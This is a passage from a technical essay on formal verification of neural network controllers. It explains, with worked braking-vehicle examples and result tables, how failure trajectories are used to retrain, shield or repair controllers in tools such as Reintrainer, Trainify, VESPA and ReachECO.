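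*Closing the Loop* comes closest to a direct comparison, because all six tools analyze the same equations. But it measures how quickly they compute enclosures, and Akinwande and colleagues deliberately left out the simulation steps that CORA and CROWN-Reach use to find violations. They also had to modify CROWN-Reach to handle jumps in time. The modified version proved one of the eight true requirements, while the original proved seven of the corresponding requirements in the competition. One of those seven was the quadrotor's, which took nearly an hour.

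A fairer test would use an environment that all the tools can represent exactly, such as the Turtlebot turning on the spot. Each tool would get the same controllers and computing time, and some controllers would contain rare failures like the notch.

Reachable sets work best when the physics is smooth, the starting set is small and most runs are safe by a good margin. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front brakes. All four tools in the competition proved that it does, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. For the same problem, an SMT solver would need 50 copies of the five-layer network and an enclosure for the air drag at every step.

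For an engineer who has a simulator as well as equations, it makes sense to follow CORA's order and simulate before computing enclosures. A few hundred simulated runs take little computation and expose common failures such as DeepRM's. If all of those runs are safe, enclosures may prove that the remaining possible runs are safe too. Solver search is most useful for starting states that neither method has settled, if the network is small and the failure would develop within about ten steps.

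## Using the trajectories to retrain, repair or reject a controller

The simplest response to a failure trajectory is to discard the controller, as Amir and colleagues did with 778 of their 780 robot policies. This works only if another candidate passes. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 controllers for each of two navigation tasks and found none that was safe for every input. An engineer in that position has to change a failing controller, but can't tell from the trajectory alone which of the controller's decisions to change.

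### Which state to correct

The braking vehicle's crash at depth 4 runs through the (distance, speed) pairs (5, 2), (3, 2), (1, 2) and (−1, 0). Correcting the last decision before the crash, at (1, 2), would not prevent it, because braking takes effect a step late and the next distance is −1 however hard the vehicle brakes.

Braking by b at (3, 2) leads to the state (1, 2 − b), and the distance after that is 1 − (2 − b) = b − 1. Any b above 1 therefore prevents the crash. Braking at (5, 2) lowers the speed for two steps instead of one, so half as much is enough:

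| Correction at | Braking needed to prevent the crash |
|---|---|
| (5, 2) | more than 0.5 |
| (3, 2) | more than 1 |
| (1, 2) | no amount is enough |

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of states from which a failure is eventually unavoidable the losing set. For this vehicle, it contains every state whose distance is no greater than its speed. If the brake were weaker and could lower the speed by at most 1 per step, the losing set would also contain (3, 2), and the engineer would have to go back to (5, 2). For complicated systems, the exact losing set can be impossible to compute.

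A correction also affects other runs. The braking network receives only the distance, so braking harder at distance 3 applies to slow vehicles as well as fast ones. Training on the single state (3, 2) might change the network's output only very close to distance 3. A vehicle that starts at (5.1, 2) would then miss the correction, pass through distances 3.1 and 1.1, and crash at −0.9.

A broader repair is to start braking at distance 4.5, with N(d) = ReLU(4.5 − d). The smallest distance in any run is then 4.5 − 2v, where v is the starting speed, so every start in the box is safe by at least 0.5. However, a vehicle with speed 1 and a realistic brake now stops 2.5 units from the obstacle instead of 1. If the controller is rewarded for parking close, the repair lowers its reward. If the vehicle is also required to stop within 2 units of the obstacle, the repair introduces a new failure.

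### Changing the rewards or the states

Yang and colleagues use their verification tool, Reinfier, inside a training program called Reintrainer. Reintrainer trains the controller for a while, verifies it, adjusts the rewards and repeats until the solver proves every requirement.

When a requirement fails, Reinfier measures by how much. Suppose the network's output has to stay above 0 for all positive inputs. A binary search might find that it only stays above −5, and after another round of training, above −2. Reinfier also measures how strongly each input affects the output near the edge of the region the requirement covers. Reintrainer turns these measurements into penalties that grow with the size of a violation and applies them to runs recorded during training. The controller learns from states it visited in training, and the solver's counterexamples only help to set the penalties.

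For requirements that span several steps, Reintrainer passes a share of each penalty back to the previous step. With a share of one half, a penalty of 1 at the vehicle's crash becomes 0.5 at (1, 2), 0.25 at (3, 2) and 0.125 at (5, 2). The penalty is larger at (1, 2), where nothing could prevent the crash, than at (3, 2) and (5, 2), where braking would have prevented it. This needn't mislead the controller, because reinforcement learning also counts later rewards when evaluating an action, and braking at (3, 2) avoids the penalty at (1, 2).

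*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the edges of the current box instead of the exact state, so the network takes the same action everywhere in the box. The tool can then verify a finite graph of boxes without analyzing the inside of the network. If a requirement fails in some box, the tool cuts the box in half and resumes training. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, for example, it might split the range of positions from 0 to 0.2 at 0.1.

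The cut allows the network to act differently in the two halves, but it learns what to do there only from the ordinary reward. Trainify also cuts only along variables that appear in the requirement. The vehicle's crash condition includes distance but not speed, so if one box contains both (3, 1) and (3, 2), no cut would separate the slow vehicle from the fast one. The controller could still learn to brake early for both. Trainify doesn't check whether a counterexample is real before cutting. A spurious one leads to extra training rounds but does not invalidate the final proof.

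Trainify verified all 16 combinations of task, network and requirement on which it was tried, and simulations found no violations. For controllers trained the ordinary way, another verifier, Verisig 2.0, proved only 8 of the 16. This comparison overstates Trainify's advantage, because Verisig could not handle the type of requirement in six of the other eight. Simulations did find violations in three of those eight.

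Yang and colleagues later compared both methods with ordinary training on the same six tasks. The table gives the average reward over 100 episodes and the result of verifying the final controller:

| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | −101.92, proved | −103.81, violated | −103.82, violated |
| Cart balancing a pole | 500, proved | 500, violated | 500, violated |
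| Pendulum | −132.88, proved | −328.86, proved | −142.90, proved |
| Nonlinear system B1 | −119.14, proved | −122.00, proved | −122.00, proved |
| Nonlinear system B2 | −20.77, proved | −23.72, proved | −20.85, proved |
| Cart with rotating arm (two networks) | −50, proved | −50, violated | −50, violated |

Reintrainer met every requirement without losing reward. It tied with ordinary training on two of the tasks, and for the car and the pendulum the difference was small compared with the spread between episodes, so the results don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that it significantly outperforms ordinary training in all cases.

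Trainify satisfied only the requirements that ordinary training also satisfied. Yang and colleagues say this is because it subdivides states but has no mechanism to discourage unwanted actions. It also lost a lot of reward on the pendulum, although Jin and colleagues claim that it does not sacrifice reward. The results for the cart with the rotating arm also conflict, because Jin and colleagues had proved a requirement for both of its networks. That requirement covered a limited number of steps, so the two papers may have used different requirements.

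Three of the six requirements in this comparison concern a single action. For example, a car moving right at high speed at the bottom of the valley must not accelerate to the left. For these requirements, there is no choice about which state to correct. Each task also had only one requirement, so the comparison did not test whether the penalties caused new failures of other kinds.

### Overriding the network only where it may fail

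A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the controller carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. In Corsi and colleagues' simpler task, where a particle moves toward a target and must avoid obstacles, the five best controllers had no collisions in 100 trial runs, but the solver found an input for each that could lead to a collision. In a further test, 0.21% to 0.62% of runs ended in a collision without a shield, and none did with a shield. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action made the controller 31 to 40 times slower.

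Corsi and colleagues therefore use verification to find where the shield can stay off. A sampling program first divides the inputs into regions that look safe and regions where it has found a violation. Marabou then tries to prove the first group safe, and any region with a counterexample moves to the second. This took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per controller. There can be around 60,000 unsafe regions, so the method merges neighboring ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but they make it much quicker to check whether the current state is in an unsafe region.

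During use, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. In the second task, robot navigation without a map, the slowdown fell from more than 4 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check to save time, so the regions for that task are only probably safe.

The shield has to act while it can still prevent a failure. Marabou's queries here cover one evaluation of the network, so the requirement must account for later steps. For the braking vehicle, a rule against crashing in the next step would activate the shield at (1, 2), when it is too late to prevent the crash. A better rule is that the next distance must be above 0 and greater than the next speed. At (3, 2) this requires braking by more than 1, and a vehicle that has obeyed the rule from the start never reaches (1, 2).

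A shield leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it can't make the controller forget anything it has learned. Its replacement actions are safe but may earn less reward. In their main results, Corsi and colleagues report collisions and computing time, not lost reward.

### Retraining from earlier states

*VESPA*, which works on decision-tree policies, uses failures as starting points for more training. When the verifier finds a set of states that violates the requirement, the method traces the set backward through the recorded actions. For a cart balancing a pole, it goes back 10 steps, a number chosen by experiment. For a car that must reach a hilltop within 200 steps, it goes back all 200, because the mistake may have happened at the beginning.

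Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier regions and the other half start normally, so that the policy doesn't get worse at what it already does well. After 100,000 training steps, the program verifies the new policy. It discards a cart policy if the proof covers fewer steps than before, and it accepts a car policy only if the policy provably succeeds from more of the starting positions.

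The experiments include the comparison that a test of counterexamples needs: the same loop with the same verification, but with all episodes starting normally.

| Result | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cart: average steps proved safe, initially 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart: average return, initially 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Car: policies proved to reach the goal from every start | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
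| Car: average return, initially 84 | 92 | 92 |

For the cart, counterexamples mainly saved time. After two rounds, the proofs for the version with counterexamples covered at least 85.1 steps on average, a level that the version without them reached only after ten. After three rounds, the version with counterexamples was ahead in 26 of 48 pairs and behind in 5. Later comparisons are less clear because the verifier often ran out of memory. No cart policy was proved safe for the full 200 steps.

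The evidence from the car is weaker. Both versions ended with a proof in 42 of the 60 pairs, only the version with counterexamples did in 11, and only the version without them did in 4. If counterexamples made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about one time in eight.

The cart's lower return indicates new failures. An episode earns one point for each step, up to 500, until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. The drop from 496 to 423 therefore means that the retrained policies fail earlier on average, even though their proofs cover more steps. The median return is still 492, so most of the drop comes from a minority of policies that became much worse. According to the paper, the drop probably occurred because the new training episodes ended at step 200, so the policies weren't trained on later steps.

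### Correcting a whole trajectory

ReachECO, a tool by Kresse and colleagues, searches for the decision to correct instead of going back a fixed number of steps. It requires a controller that takes the same action throughout each of many small cells of the state space, such as the networks of Boolean lookup tables they use. It therefore would not work directly on a ReLU network such as Aurora's.

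On a version of the braking vehicle divided into cells, ReachECO would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It computes the reachable states forward in time until it finds that (1, 2) leads to a crash.
2. It tries other actions at (1, 2). None helps, so it can add this state to the losing set.
3. It goes back to (3, 2) and looks for an action that keeps the vehicle safe for two steps. Braking by 1.5 works, for example.
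4. It records all the working actions that it has tried. After repeating this for the other failures, it chooses one action for each cell that satisfies all the records, and prefers actions close to the original ones.
5. It verifies the new controller, starting from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

Step 4 can fail because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. The tool then goes further back to try to separate the two failures. If it reaches the initial states without finding a solution, it returns "unknown". Step 5 is necessary even though the controller stays the same outside the corrected cells, because a new action can lead the vehicle into states it never used to visit.

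Kresse and colleagues first tested ReachECO on five controllers for a car following another car, and it repaired all five and proved them safe for runs of any length. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For the larger of two starting regions, some corrections required a search 11 or more steps deep. On the smaller region, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds without information about the losing set, 29 seconds when the tool collected losing states as it went, and 3 seconds when it started with the exact set.

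They also repaired and verified three of their own cell-based controllers, not the competition's network, for the spacecraft docking problem. They followed each run until the spacecraft had docked, which took more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes and another needed 5 corrected cells. The third had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs and needed 3,309 corrected cells, less than 0.001% of its total. None of the three lost reward.

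The proof covers only runs that start in the chosen region. The controller that needed no changes still fails in 4.4% of simulated runs from a wider circle of starting positions.

In a third task, a car had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, but its enclosure overlapped with an obstacle after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The simulated runs almost never reach several of these cells. The tool may have fixed a rare failure there, or it may have changed the controller to suit an enclosure that was too loose.

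### Do counterexamples make a controller safe?

Counterexamples are commonly added to the training data, but a verifier must still prove the resulting controller safe. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the training program searches for counterexamples with a quick heuristic and adds them to the data. If an SMT solver then finds more, the program adds those too and continues training. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar loop for a function that marks out a safe region. That loop stops when verification succeeds, or fails if a time limit expires first.

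Kresse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a controller on counterexamples is not guaranteed to end, because each round changes the whole network and can create new failures while removing old ones.

In the car-following tests, two fine-tuning loops did end with a proof. Both were given the exact losing set, the states from which it is too late to avoid failure. They changed about 97% and 48% of the controller's behavior, far more than necessary, since ReachECO changed 8% with the same information. STLGym, which rewards the controller for satisfying the requirement, did not have the losing set. After another 200,000 training steps, none of its controllers was safe in every simulated run, and some lost a lot of reward.

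Counterexamples help direct training toward failures it would otherwise miss. In *VESPA*'s tests, one decision tree with a nearly perfect return failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, and ordinary training would almost never have begun an episode from one of them. But someone still has to verify the retrained controller against every requirement, including those it passed before, and measure its reward again. *VESPA*'s rule for accepting cart policies compared only proof lengths. Requiring a minimum return as well would have excluded the policies that became much worse.
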